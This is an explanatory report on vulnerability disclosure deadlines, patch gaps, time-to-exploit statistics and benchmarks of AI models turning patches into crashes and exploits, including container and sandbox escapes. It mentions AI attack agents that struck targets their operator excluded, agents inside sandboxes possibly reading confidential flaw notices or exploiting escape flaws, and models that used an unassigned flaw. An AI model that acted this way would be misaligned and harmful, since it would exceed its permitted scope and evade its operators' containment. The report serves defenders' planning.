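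They also disagree about what to do once a fix is out. Anthropic still holds back the full details for 30 days so that users have time to install the fix. Silvanovich considers such a delay pointless now, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the fix almost immediately, and she thinks the delay can do harm by giving users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's own advice to companies is in tension with its policy, since *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* describes turning a patch into an exploit as exactly the sort of mechanical analysis that AI models excel at.

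The delay probably still hinders attackers who have little skill and no good model. It protects someone running a sandbox much less, because the possible attacker there is by definition a capable model.

### Why open-source fixes are visible early

A company that sells closed software can write a fix in private and send it to customers in one step, but open-source developers usually work in public. Someone proposes a change, others review it, a maintainer merges it into the source code, and a release follows later. The PHP Foundation recommends that maintainers merge the fix, release it, and only then publish the advisory that tells users why they need it. Anyone who watches the source code can therefore see the fix before users get the warning. The Firefox fixes described in the first section became visible early in this way.

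Some projects avoid this by preparing the fix in private. In September 2026, Willison and Alex Garcia spent almost a week fixing flaws in Datasette, a tool for publishing data, in a repository that only the two of them shared. This is practical for two people, but for the Linux kernel it would exclude most of the people who might spot a mistake in the fix, and the kernel developers say that broad public review produces better fixes.

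The delay grows when one project's code is used in another's product. Willis (2025) calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap", the time between the original developers having a fix and the product's makers including it. An operator's sandbox has several such chains from developer to product maker, one each for the kernel, the container software and any services the agent can reach.

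Project Zero tried to shorten the gap by giving notice early. From July 2025, about a week after each report, it published the maker, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline would expire. Companies further down the chain could then ask about a fix instead of waiting to hear of one. Willis expected the notices not to help attackers because they contained no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the idea. The announcement of the new policy in November 2026 does not mention the notices.

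Willis's 2025 reassurance depends on a product name being useless to an attacker. A year later, an open-source maintainer argued that even a hint is enough for an attacker.

### Madhavapeddy's rumour

In August 2026 a researcher reported a flaw in a web server library for OCaml, a programming language. *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the flaw's entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, records that the report arrived on 11 August, the proposed fix went up for public review on 14 August and the release followed on 20 August. Nine days from report to release is far quicker than any of the disclosure deadlines requires.

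Madhavapeddy thought it was too slow. Within about ten minutes of the fix going up for review, his website was receiving probes that matched the flaw, and he took this to mean that automated tools were monitoring public source code. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quotes his account.

Madhavapeddy then ran his own test, giving an AI agent only a rough idea of the flaw. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found the flaw and produced an exploit in under a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. He concluded that he could have exploited the flaw well before the patch was public, and that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" for attackers.

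Willison commented that discovery this fast appears incompatible with how open-source projects now handle embargoes. Schneier (2026) quoted both men in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* and added a sentence of agreement. Bruce Schneier is one of the best-known writers on computer security, so the argument spread widely, but all the evidence about this flaw comes from one maintainer.

The ten-minute probes are the weaker half of that evidence. They came after the fix was public, so they are not evidence about rumours. Automated scanners also send similar requests to web servers all day, so without a count of how many the site received on an ordinary day, it is hard to know whether these probes were related to the fix's publication.

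The test with the agents is relevant to rumours, and it is more convincing because anyone can repeat it with another flaw. But Madhavapeddy already knew what the flaw was when he wrote the description, and he may have given away more than a real rumour would. The flaw was also of an old, well-understood kind, in a fairly small library. A rumour about the Linux kernel would leave an agent with tens of millions of lines of code to search, and a kernel flaw is usually much harder to exploit once found.

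The PHP flaws are a partial second case of a rumour leading to an exploit within hours. On 20 October their two CVE numbers began to circulate online, without technical details and with the wrong severity score. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Exploits were circulating by the evening of the 20th, but in the meantime the security firm Calif had mistakenly published a video of its own exploit at work. The PHP Foundation says that the video sped up the development of other exploits, so the effect of the leaked numbers can't now be separated from that of the video.

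The same case also counts against the strongest reading of Madhavapeddy's argument. The PHP flaws apparently stayed secret for eight weeks, in some of the most heavily used software on the web, when good AI models were widely available. Embargoes can still work as long as nothing leaks. From the two cases, an operator can safely conclude only that a flaw is effectively public once its fix is visible in public source code, and that even a vague description may be enough to reveal a simple flaw.

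### More flaws than anyone can fix

All these policies assume that makers can keep up with the reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software, and on 2 November 2026 they were as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
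| Reported to developers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the developers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic knew of fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. The reported total includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without the outside firms checking them, and some of those may be mistakes. Anthropic knew of fixes for under 2% of everything the models had found, a share that Carlini and colleagues had put at under 1% in April. The share hardly changed over seven months of work because the models kept finding more flaws.

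Anthropic had confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported because it lacked the people to do so. The projects that receive such reports have a backlog too. Rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years. In a single month of 2026 it received more than 40, and about three quarters of them contained something that needed attention, according to its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, whom Willison quotes.

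Craig-Wood also reports that GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, now takes three or four weeks to assign CVE numbers to rclone's flaws, up from two or three days, so he releases fixes without them. The OCaml flaw got its number on 29 August, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026), 15 days after the fix was public. Until a flaw has a number, a scan for CVE numbers cannot find it and it cannot enter the KEV catalog, so the shorter federal deadlines that come with a listing cannot start.

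The backlog includes flaws in sandbox components. The flaws Anthropic has published include two in the Linux kernel, one in runc, the program that starts containers on many systems, and one in Firecracker, which runs microVMs. Carlini and colleagues also reported a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine program. The flaw was still unpatched in April, though their model failed to build a working exploit for it. Anthropic does not name an affected project until the disclosure period ends, so operators cannot find out how many of the unpublished flaws are in the software that contains their agents.

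Deadlines have not eliminated the backlog of unpublished flaws, partly because Anthropic has not always enforced them. Earlier in 2026, VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that serious flaws were overdue. It gave the developers another 30 days and said it would publish the overdue reports under the policy that starts on 1 January 2027. A month after that policy starts, Project Zero will cut its limit to 60 days. Many flaws will probably become public early in 2027 without patches, so it would be sensible for operators to decide before then which agents they can pause.

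### Who knows before the operator does

More than two parties usually know about an embargoed flaw. Anthropic uses six outside security firms to check its findings, and OpenAI may pass a report to government agencies without the maker's consent. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the linux-distros list's many members include representatives of Debian, Amazon Linux, Microsoft's Linux group and Container-Optimized OS, a Google system for machines that run containers.

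A company that only runs sandboxes for its own agents cannot join the list. The membership rules, as posted to the oss-sec mailing list, require a distribution with users outside the member's own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within ten days. The PHP leak showed that there are good reasons to keep the list small, but this means an operator who rents machines from a large cloud company may learn about a kernel flaw up to two weeks after that company does.

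AI developers have a different kind of advantage because they both find flaws and run many agents. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, a member of its disclosure team checks whether the company uses that software and, if so, brings in the relevant teams. Any responsible company would do this, but it means OpenAI can protect its own sandboxes from a flaw while other people's are still vulnerable.

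In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large companies and organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected to the terms in May, writing to the company that no one "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic changed the terms that month to let partners warn others (The Next Web, *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*). Partners don't have to do so, however, and the change doesn't help a small operator with no contacts among them.

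Giving operators more warning would mean more people could leak the flaw. Many companies also now let agents read their mail, tickets and internal documents, so a confidential notice about a sandbox flaw could reach the agent inside the sandbox on the same day it reached the security team.

The agent may be able to find the flaw without the published notice. An embargo keeps a flaw from people who have not found it, and finding it used to take an expert weeks or months. In Anthropic's programme, a model finds the flaws, and it belongs to the same family as the models that customers run as agents. Most of the software around a sandbox is open source, so such an agent can often read the same code. It would still have to look for flaws, and the figures above do not show how often an agent would do that during ordinary work.

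## How soon flaws are exploited in real attacks

Judgments about how long a flaw can safely stay unpatched are usually based on past attacks. The best-known figure comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. It estimates that the mean time-to-exploit in 2025 was minus seven days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

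Minus seven is an average over a particular set of flaws, and it can be negative even if attackers first exploited most of those flaws after the patch. No deadline could help if attackers exploited every flaw before its patch, but the average does not show that they did.

### Choosing the dates

Time-to-exploit depends on the starting date. Mandiant starts from the patch's release and counts the days before it as well as after, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Others start from the day the flaw became public, which may be before or after the patch.

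Suppose the invented kernel flaw from the first section was first exploited on 5 April. The time-to-exploit is 11 days when counted from the source fix on 25 March, three days from the CVE on 2 April, and minus four days from the package on 9 April, since the attack came before the package.

It is also unclear whether this was a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the part of Google that tracks attackers, defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. A source code change that most users cannot yet install may or may not count as a publicly available patch. This ambiguity is smaller for commercial software, where the fix and the update usually arrive together, but most sandboxes consist of open-source software.

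The date of the first exploitation is even less certain. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, this date often stays private, or the public learns only the month or quarter, so some dates behind Mandiant's 2023 figure are estimates. Sometimes nobody can recover the date. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days and so have no record of how the intruders got in.

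If investigators miss the earliest attacks, the first one they know of comes later than the real first one. The true mean is therefore probably lower than the published one.

### How the mean fell below zero

The first three figures below come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

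| Period | Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SC Media misreads the 2023 figure in its headline. The five days are an average over zero-days and n-days together. They cannot be the time attackers take to exploit a zero-day after the patch, because attackers exploit zero-days before a patch exists.

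Ten invented flaws show how such an average behaves. The numbers are the days from the patch to the first known exploitation:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −40 | −20 | −10 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 55 |

The ten values add up to −70 days, so the mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's. Yet attackers first exploited six of the ten flaws after the patch, by an average of almost 17 days. The median, midway between the fifth and sixth values, is +1.5 days.

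The mean depends heavily on flaw A, which someone used quietly for more than three months. Without it, the mean would be plus 3.3 days, while the median would only rise from 1.5 days to two. If an investigator traces one old break-in a few months further back, the mean can change sign even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

The individual values are more useful to an operator than either average. An operator who installs every patch three days after its release fixes flaws G to J before anyone has used them. A 14-day routine fixes only I and J in time, and a 30-day routine only J. No routine is fast enough to prevent the first attacks on A to D.

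Attacks on a flaw usually continue after the first victim. The three flaws that Mandiant met most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business servers open to the internet. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more groups started after it. An organisation that installed the patch at once was still protected from those three. The flaw's time-to-exploit is negative despite the later attacks, because the figure depends only on the first one.

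### What the series leaves open

Mandiant's 2023 sample had 138 exploited flaws. matthewnichols's *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (2024), a summary on Google's community site, counts 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days. If the five-day mean covers all 138, the times total 690 days. Zero-days add zero or negative days to that total, so the n-days must have averaged at least about 17 days. Operators had some time to patch many of the n-days, even though 70% of the sample were zero-days.

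Help Net Security attributes the drop in 2023 to zero-days far outnumbering n-days and to attackers exploiting n-days sooner. The later drop is harder to explain, because the mean fell by 12 days between 2023 and 2025 while the number of zero-days Google tracked went from 100 in 2023 to 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*.

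The mean may have dropped for one or more of these reasons: attackers used their zero-days for longer before anyone noticed, investigators became better at tracing early use, attackers exploited n-days faster, or the sample contained fewer n-days. Only faster exploitation of n-days would be a reason to shorten a patch deadline, and its share of the drop cannot be determined from the mean alone.

AI probably explains little of this drop, since the mean fell below zero before attackers had the tools they used in 2026. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

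### The five days before a KEV listing

Rapid7, another security company, reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in the KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026).

CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, so operators do not have five safe days. Suppose attackers use flaw F two days after publication, the victim notices on day 12, and CISA lists the flaw on day 13. The time-to-exploit is two days, but the listing delay is 13. An organisation that waits for the listing to start work has by then been open to attack for 11 days.

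The two measures differ most for zero-days. Suppose the maker publishes flaw A together with its patch and CISA lists it the next day. The listing delay is one day, while Mandiant would record minus 100 days. Listing delays are rarely negative because a flaw needs a CVE number before CISA can list it. Rapid7's figure for a year full of zero-days would therefore be small and positive while Mandiant's would be large and negative, without the two contradicting each other.

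Rapid7's figure is a median, so half of the listings took at least five days. CISA also sometimes lists flaws that are years old, as it did in August 2026. Such cases can greatly raise the mean while hardly changing the median, so the mean delay should be well above five days. Neither average is a good basis for a deadline, because operators need to know how many attacks come before the patch is installed.

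CISA's 2021 figures give the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used within a given time, such as three quarters within 28 days. The figures are old, but they are more useful for choosing a deadline than a newer average time to exploitation, because they show what share of the attacks came after a given deadline.

### The flaws that nobody exploits

All of these numbers cover only exploited flaws, which made up under 4% of all CVEs by CISA's 2021 count. If three quarters of those are attacked within 28 days, the chance that a randomly chosen flaw is attacked anywhere in the world in that time is at most about 3%.

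If an operator knows only a flaw's number, the flaw will probably never be exploited, but if it is, the first attack will probably come within a month. People who argue for short deadlines tend to cite how soon attacks come, while people who have to install the patches tend to cite how few flaws are attacked. An organisation whose public servers have 200 new flaws in a year should expect up to six of them to come under attack somewhere within four weeks of publication, but it won't know which ones when they are published.

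An organisation can still make a good guess about which flaws attackers will exploit. According to Rapid7, attackers prefer flaws that work reliably, require no login and let them steal data quickly. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale cites a study that tested a simple filter on 28,377 flaws. The filter checks the KEV catalog, then a published estimate of how likely exploitation is, then the CVSS score. It caught 85.6% of the exploited flaws and cut urgent patching work by about 95%. But it missed roughly one exploited flaw in seven, which is a lot if the organisation has postponed patching everything the filter didn't flag.

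The group of flaws that attackers leave alone may be shrinking. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. It also found far fewer flaws that seemed likely to be attacked but were not. Part of the rise may come from better detection. But if AI makes exploits easier to develop, attackers will have less reason to be selective about which flaws they exploit, and the old 4% figure will become a poor guide.

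### Attacks in 2026

Two of the fastest cases involve software that people use to build AI systems. Kale reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for assembling AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, although nobody had published an exploit. They exploited a flaw in Marimo, a Python notebook program, 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. Kale doesn't give the number of victims for either. FedRAMP's 12-hour limit for the worst flaws, the shortest in the rules described earlier, would have been short enough to prevent the Langflow attack but not the Marimo one.

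The campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, is better documented. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in it when the company released emergency patches in late August. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used AI models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. On 31 August, four days after the disclosure, a different attacker started a much larger campaign.

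GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reconstructs that campaign. GreyNoise runs sensors on the internet that attract attackers so that it can watch what they do. It attributes the campaign to a person or group who probably speaks Russian. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* that the attacker used AI agents for most of the work and reached a first real victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. At one point the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By GreyNoise's count, they compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries.

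Patching could still have protected almost all of these victims, even though PaperCut's time-to-exploit is negative. A deadline of three days from disclosure would have expired on 30 August, a day before the campaign. A 14-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, the day after GreyNoise published its findings, and a 30-day deadline on 26 September. An organisation could have met either of the longer deadlines after the agents had already compromised its server.

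The agents also attacked organisations in several countries that their operator had told them to avoid, including Russia and China, so even the operator did not fully control which machines they targeted.

A flaw in NetScaler Gateway, Citrix's software for remote access to company networks, also had a negative time-to-exploit. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* describes an attempt to exploit it on 24 September, before anyone had disclosed the flaw, so no patching routine could have stopped the attack. There was no CVE-specific detection rule either, but GreyNoise's sensors flagged the activity as malicious within seconds because of how it behaved.

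It is harder to tell how soon attackers used the PHP flaws from October. Exploits were circulating before the official fix, but the extent of successful attacks was unclear. Some published exploits also do not work. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google complains of a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". Counting from a patch to the first published exploit would therefore make attackers look faster than they are.

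### Tools that start from the patch

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported one. Google's analysts had found an exposed server with a program called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The program monitored popular web applications for new patches, compared the code before and after each patch, and wrote and launched an attack without a person directing it.

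The server also held data stolen from victims, so its owner had broken into at least one system. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the program had successfully attacked. A comment in the program's settings described it as a pilot. The program is good evidence that attackers have started to automate the step from patch to attack, but it provides almost no evidence of how often this works.

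Google expects more n-day exploitation, because a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to study, whereas a search for an unknown flaw may have to cover an entire program. Attackers with AI may therefore find n-days a better use of their time than zero-days. If Google is right, the time between patch and exploit will shrink fastest, and that is the part of time-to-exploit that operators can influence.

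The latest counts do not show such a shift away from zero-days. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, and both disclosures and exploits had nearly doubled since January. One month is a small sample, and Google revises its counts as it learns of earlier incidents, but for now attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws of both kinds.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. *CISA Urges Agencies to Patch as AI Agents Speed Up Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reports that on 1 December CISA urged organisations to patch because hackers were using AI agents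 to speed up their attacks. Google and GreyNoise have an interest in alarming people because they sell defences against such attacks, but the FBI and CISA have no such interest and describe the same trend.

### Thirty days on an exposed system

A 30-day limit is too long when strangers can exploit a flaw in an exposed system without logging in. By CISA's 2021 figures, attackers had exploited about three quarters of the flaws in its sample before a 30-day limit would have run out, and in the 2026 cases they took hours or days. This argument would be just as strong if Mandiant had found a mean of plus ten days instead of minus seven.

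For most other flaws, a 30-day deadline does no harm, because no attacker ever exploits them. Shortening the deadline for every flaw would occupy the staff needed for the few urgent patches. The evidence therefore supports sorting flaws first, as BOD 26-04 does, more than it supports any single deadline.

Even a three-day limit would have been too slow for Langflow and Marimo, and an operator who tests updates before installing them will often need longer than that. PaperCut advised its customers to restrict access to the server from the public internet. This is usually much faster than testing and installing an update, and it would have kept the agents out even without the patch, because they were attacking from outside.

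### Machines that outsiders cannot reach

None of these statistics measures how soon an attacker would exploit a flaw on a machine closed to outsiders. GreyNoise's sensors sit on the internet. Mandiant learns about attacks mostly by investigating them after an intruder has got in, and in 2025 the most common way in was an exploit, at 32% of intrusions. A flaw that works only from inside a machine gets into these records if an intruder enters another way, uses the flaw, and leaves enough traces for an investigator to identify it.

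Such cases are also rare because intruders often have easier options. In 43.9% of the incidents that Rapid7 dealt with in 2025, the weakness was a valid account without a second login step, so the attacker needed only a stolen password. An intruder who can log in as an administrator has no use for a kernel flaw. Attacks through such flaws may be rare because outsiders seldom need them, so their rarity does not show that the flaws are hard to use.

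This also affects the filters, because any estimate of the likelihood of exploitation relies on past attacks, mostly by outsiders with the preferences that Rapid7 describes. A kernel flaw that lets a program leave its container may score low on such an estimate because outsiders can't exploit it directly over the internet. On a host that runs agents, the fix for that flaw could be the most important patch of the month.

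Attackers target the software that runs virtual machines. The internet address used in the PaperCut campaign had earlier been used to attack Proxmox VE, which manages virtual machines on a server. Those attacks targeted installations open to the internet, so they provide no evidence of how soon someone inside a virtual machine would try to get out.

In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents that were already inside a network gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 of the 395 organisations (3%), taking between five and 144 minutes. This rate does not carry over to sandboxes, because the agents were attacking office networks and started on servers where PaperCut's software normally runs with the highest privileges. It is also unclear at how many organisations the agents tried to gain these rights, because GreyNoise counted successes.

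The operator of a sandbox host would need to know how often, and how soon, an agent given an ordinary task exploits an unpatched flaw in its sandbox boundary. Records of attacks from the internet cannot provide this information, and a host may have no recorded attacks only because nobody was in a position to see them.

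## Experiments with AI on published flaws

Records of real attacks leave out failed attempts and the flaws that nobody tried to exploit. In an experiment, researchers choose the flaws, decide when timing starts and count the failures. Several teams have tested AI models on n-days this way since 2024. The success rates range from zero to 87%, largely because the teams set very different tasks and defined success differently.

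### Early tests on web flaws

In 2024 Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent the public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 13 of them (87%). GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

Scores fell when other teams used larger sets of flaws. Shaikh's *FORGE* (2026) reports that the best system exploited 13% of the 40 critical web application flaws in CVE-Bench. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, tested three agents on 80 web flaws. The best pairing of agent and model succeeded on 22.5% of them with three tries, and no pairing exceeded 13.8% with one try.

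The small size of the 2024 sample cannot explain such a large gap. If the 15 flaws had been chosen at random, 13 successes would suggest a true rate between about 62% and 96%. The later tests must have used much harder flaws or tasks.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, the agent received only the application's source code and a description of the flaw. It had to install and configure the application, find the flaw, write an exploit and prove that it worked, all within an hour and for no more than $5. When the researchers tested installation separately, every agent got fewer than 40% of the applications running. The agents also had no browser, so they often failed to log in and never reached the faulty part of the site. The best pairing exploited none of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to an application's database. It exploited 63% of the flaws in a class that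 affects small JavaScript libraries, which are easy to install.

An attacker who targets a running website does not have to install it first. The 22.5% figure fairly reflects what agents could do unaided in 2025, but it is a poor guide to the danger of leaving a known flaw open.

A later system, CVE-GENIE, exploited 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. Setting up the software caused 110 of its failures, and running out of time or money caused 198. Shaikh, who works for the software company Dynatrace, avoided most of the installation problem by having one agent write a small application around the faulty package and another agent attack it. This system at least triggered 67.8% of 603 flaws, at $1.50 each. That success rate is probably inflated, because the first agent designs the application so that an attack can succeed.

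Shaikh also found that the success rate stayed near 68% regardless of a flaw's CVSS score or the usual published estimate of how likely it was to be exploited. If this holds for ordinary installations, a low estimate is mostly a sign that attackers have had no interest in the flaw so far, and much weaker evidence that an AI model would find it difficult to exploit.

### A crash is not yet an exploit

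Shaikh's 67.8% includes flaws that the agent only triggered. Triggering a flaw means making the faulty code misbehave, which usually causes a crash in a kernel or browser. Researchers often call an input that does this a proof of concept. A working exploit also gives the attacker control, for example by running the attacker's commands with privileges the attacker should not have.

If an agent crashes a sandbox host's kernel, every sandbox on the machine stops, which is expensive for the operator but easy to notice. An agent that gains control of the kernel can leave everything running normally, so the operator may not notice the attack.

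Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured how far models get between those two points. They used 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and left all of its normal protections on. The model received the patch and a short description. Automatic checks with random values, which a model could not guess, recorded how far it got. The table shows the number of flaws for which four of the nine models reached each stage in at least one of three attempts:

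| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained limited control behind V8's internal barrier | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got past the barrier | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the number of crashes it caused, GPT-5.5 was fairly close behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. However, Mythos Preview gained full control in 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. In a separate test with OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code, which no other publicly available model managed.

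Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt. Three attempts on each of 41 flaws cost roughly $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw on which it gained full control.

### Linux kernel flaws

The Linux kernel matters most to operators who run agents in containers. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent could turn a kernel patch into a crash. The 100 flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits, so people had already exploited each one. The agent received the patch, the source code and a virtual machine running the kernel as it was just before the fix, but had no internet access.

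With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent crashed the kernel for 56 of the 100 flaws. The average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4, and every successful one finished within 34 minutes. A second full run produced 52 crashes, for a slightly different set of flaws. After further attempts on the failures, the total levelled off at 64. The best earlier tool, which feeds the kernel large numbers of automatically generated inputs, took almost 12 hours per success on average, though on a different set of flaws.

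The agent crashed the kernel for 29% of the flaws that depend on two operations happening at almost exactly the same moment, and for 64% of the others. Crashes were easier to get than on a working host because the test kernel was set up to stop at the first memory error, whereas an ordinary kernel may carry on after a small one. Pu and colleagues did not try to turn any of the crashes into exploits.

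The researchers tested whether a vague patch is safer by removing the notes that developers attach to each change. The agent's successes fell from 56 to 39 out of 100. Kernel developers sometimes publish a fix before anyone announces that it concerns security, and this result suggests that delaying the announcement helps a little. But the agent could still often crash the kernel without one. A real attacker would first have to pick the security fix out of all the other changes, a step that the experiment skipped.

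For Anthropic's April 2026 result, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 kernel CVEs from 2024 and 2025 and asked which looked exploitable. For each of the 40 it chose, they asked it to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine, using other flaws as well if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, without human help after the first instruction. One of the two exploits that Anthropic documented took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

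Both documented exploits need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant, so they would fail against a carefully configured sandbox. The model also chose which flaws to attempt, which raises its success rate. If it had tried the other 60 and failed on all of them, the rate for the full list would still be above 20%, which is high for flaws that an operator may have left unpatched for months.

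The same post reports that Mythos Preview could not remotely exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws it had found itself, even after several thousand scans of the code, because the kernel's layers of protection stopped it. All its successes on Linux began from a program already running on the machine.

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that included 193 Linux kernel flaws. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an exploit, without seeing the patch. The model's program started under restrictions much like a container's. GPT-5.5 got past these restrictions using 22 of the flaws, and Mythos Preview using 12. When the researchers switched two standard kernel protections back on, the numbers fell to eight for GPT-5.5 and three for Mythos Preview.

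These rates are far below Carlini's, and the rules explain at least part of the difference. Two hours is a short time for kernel work. In a longer run across all 898 flaws in the benchmark, with up to six hours for each, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after two hours and reached no clear plateau. Wang and colleagues also counted an exploit only if it used the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview gained control 226 times in that benchmark, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw, sometimes after concluding that the assigned one was useless. Excluding those cases is sensible for comparing models, but which flaw the agent used matters little to an operator whose host has been compromised.

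### Anthropic's test on Firefox

Anthropic's June 2026 study, by Xiao and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of exploits with update schedules. One part covers the Firefox browser and the other covers the Windows kernel.

For Firefox, the researchers took 18 security patches to the browser's JavaScript engine, all shipped in February and March 2026. They chose this engine because most real attacks on browsers start there. They gave each model the public code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the developers' own test for the flaw, which might have given the answer away, and withheld the advisory and the original bug report. The model worked in a container without internet access.

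The first test counted crashes that occurred in the old version of the engine but not in the new one. Six models each had three attempts at each flaw. Opus 4.5 succeeded on two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash after about 12 minutes, had 13 within 40 minutes, and produced the last after about three hours.

The models then tried to turn the crashes into exploits. To be accepted by the grader, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine should never be able to open, and again it had to work only in the old version. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws. The first exploit took just under an hour, including the time to produce the crash, and the eighth took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two flaws, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other two models none.

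These times are the fastest of three attempts, measured separately for each flaw. Working through all eight patches one after another would take longer than 12 hours. But an attacker with enough money can easily run many copies of a model at once, so 12 hours is realistic for them.

The models also varied in reliability. In a further test with 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one.

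### Anthropic's test on Windows

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so an attacker has to compare the compiled files from before and after an update. The researchers supplied what an attacker could have on the day of release: both versions of the files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. All 21 flaws, which Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, let an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

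An exploit counted if it raised a low-privilege user to SYSTEM, the account with full control of a Windows machine. The graders rebuilt every submission and ran it on a fresh virtual machine. They also used a language model to check the transcript for signs of cheating.

The table gives the results for the two strongest models in both parts. The final time listed comes from SecurityWeek, and the dashes mark costs missing from Anthropic's post.

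| | Firefox, 18 flaws | Windows kernel, 21 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| First crash, Mythos Preview | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All crashes, Mythos Preview | about 3 hours | within 6 hours |
| All exploits, Mythos Preview | about 12 hours | within 18 hours |
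| Cost of the crashes, Mythos Preview | – | about $2,200 |
| Cost of the exploits, Mythos Preview | – | $15,700 |

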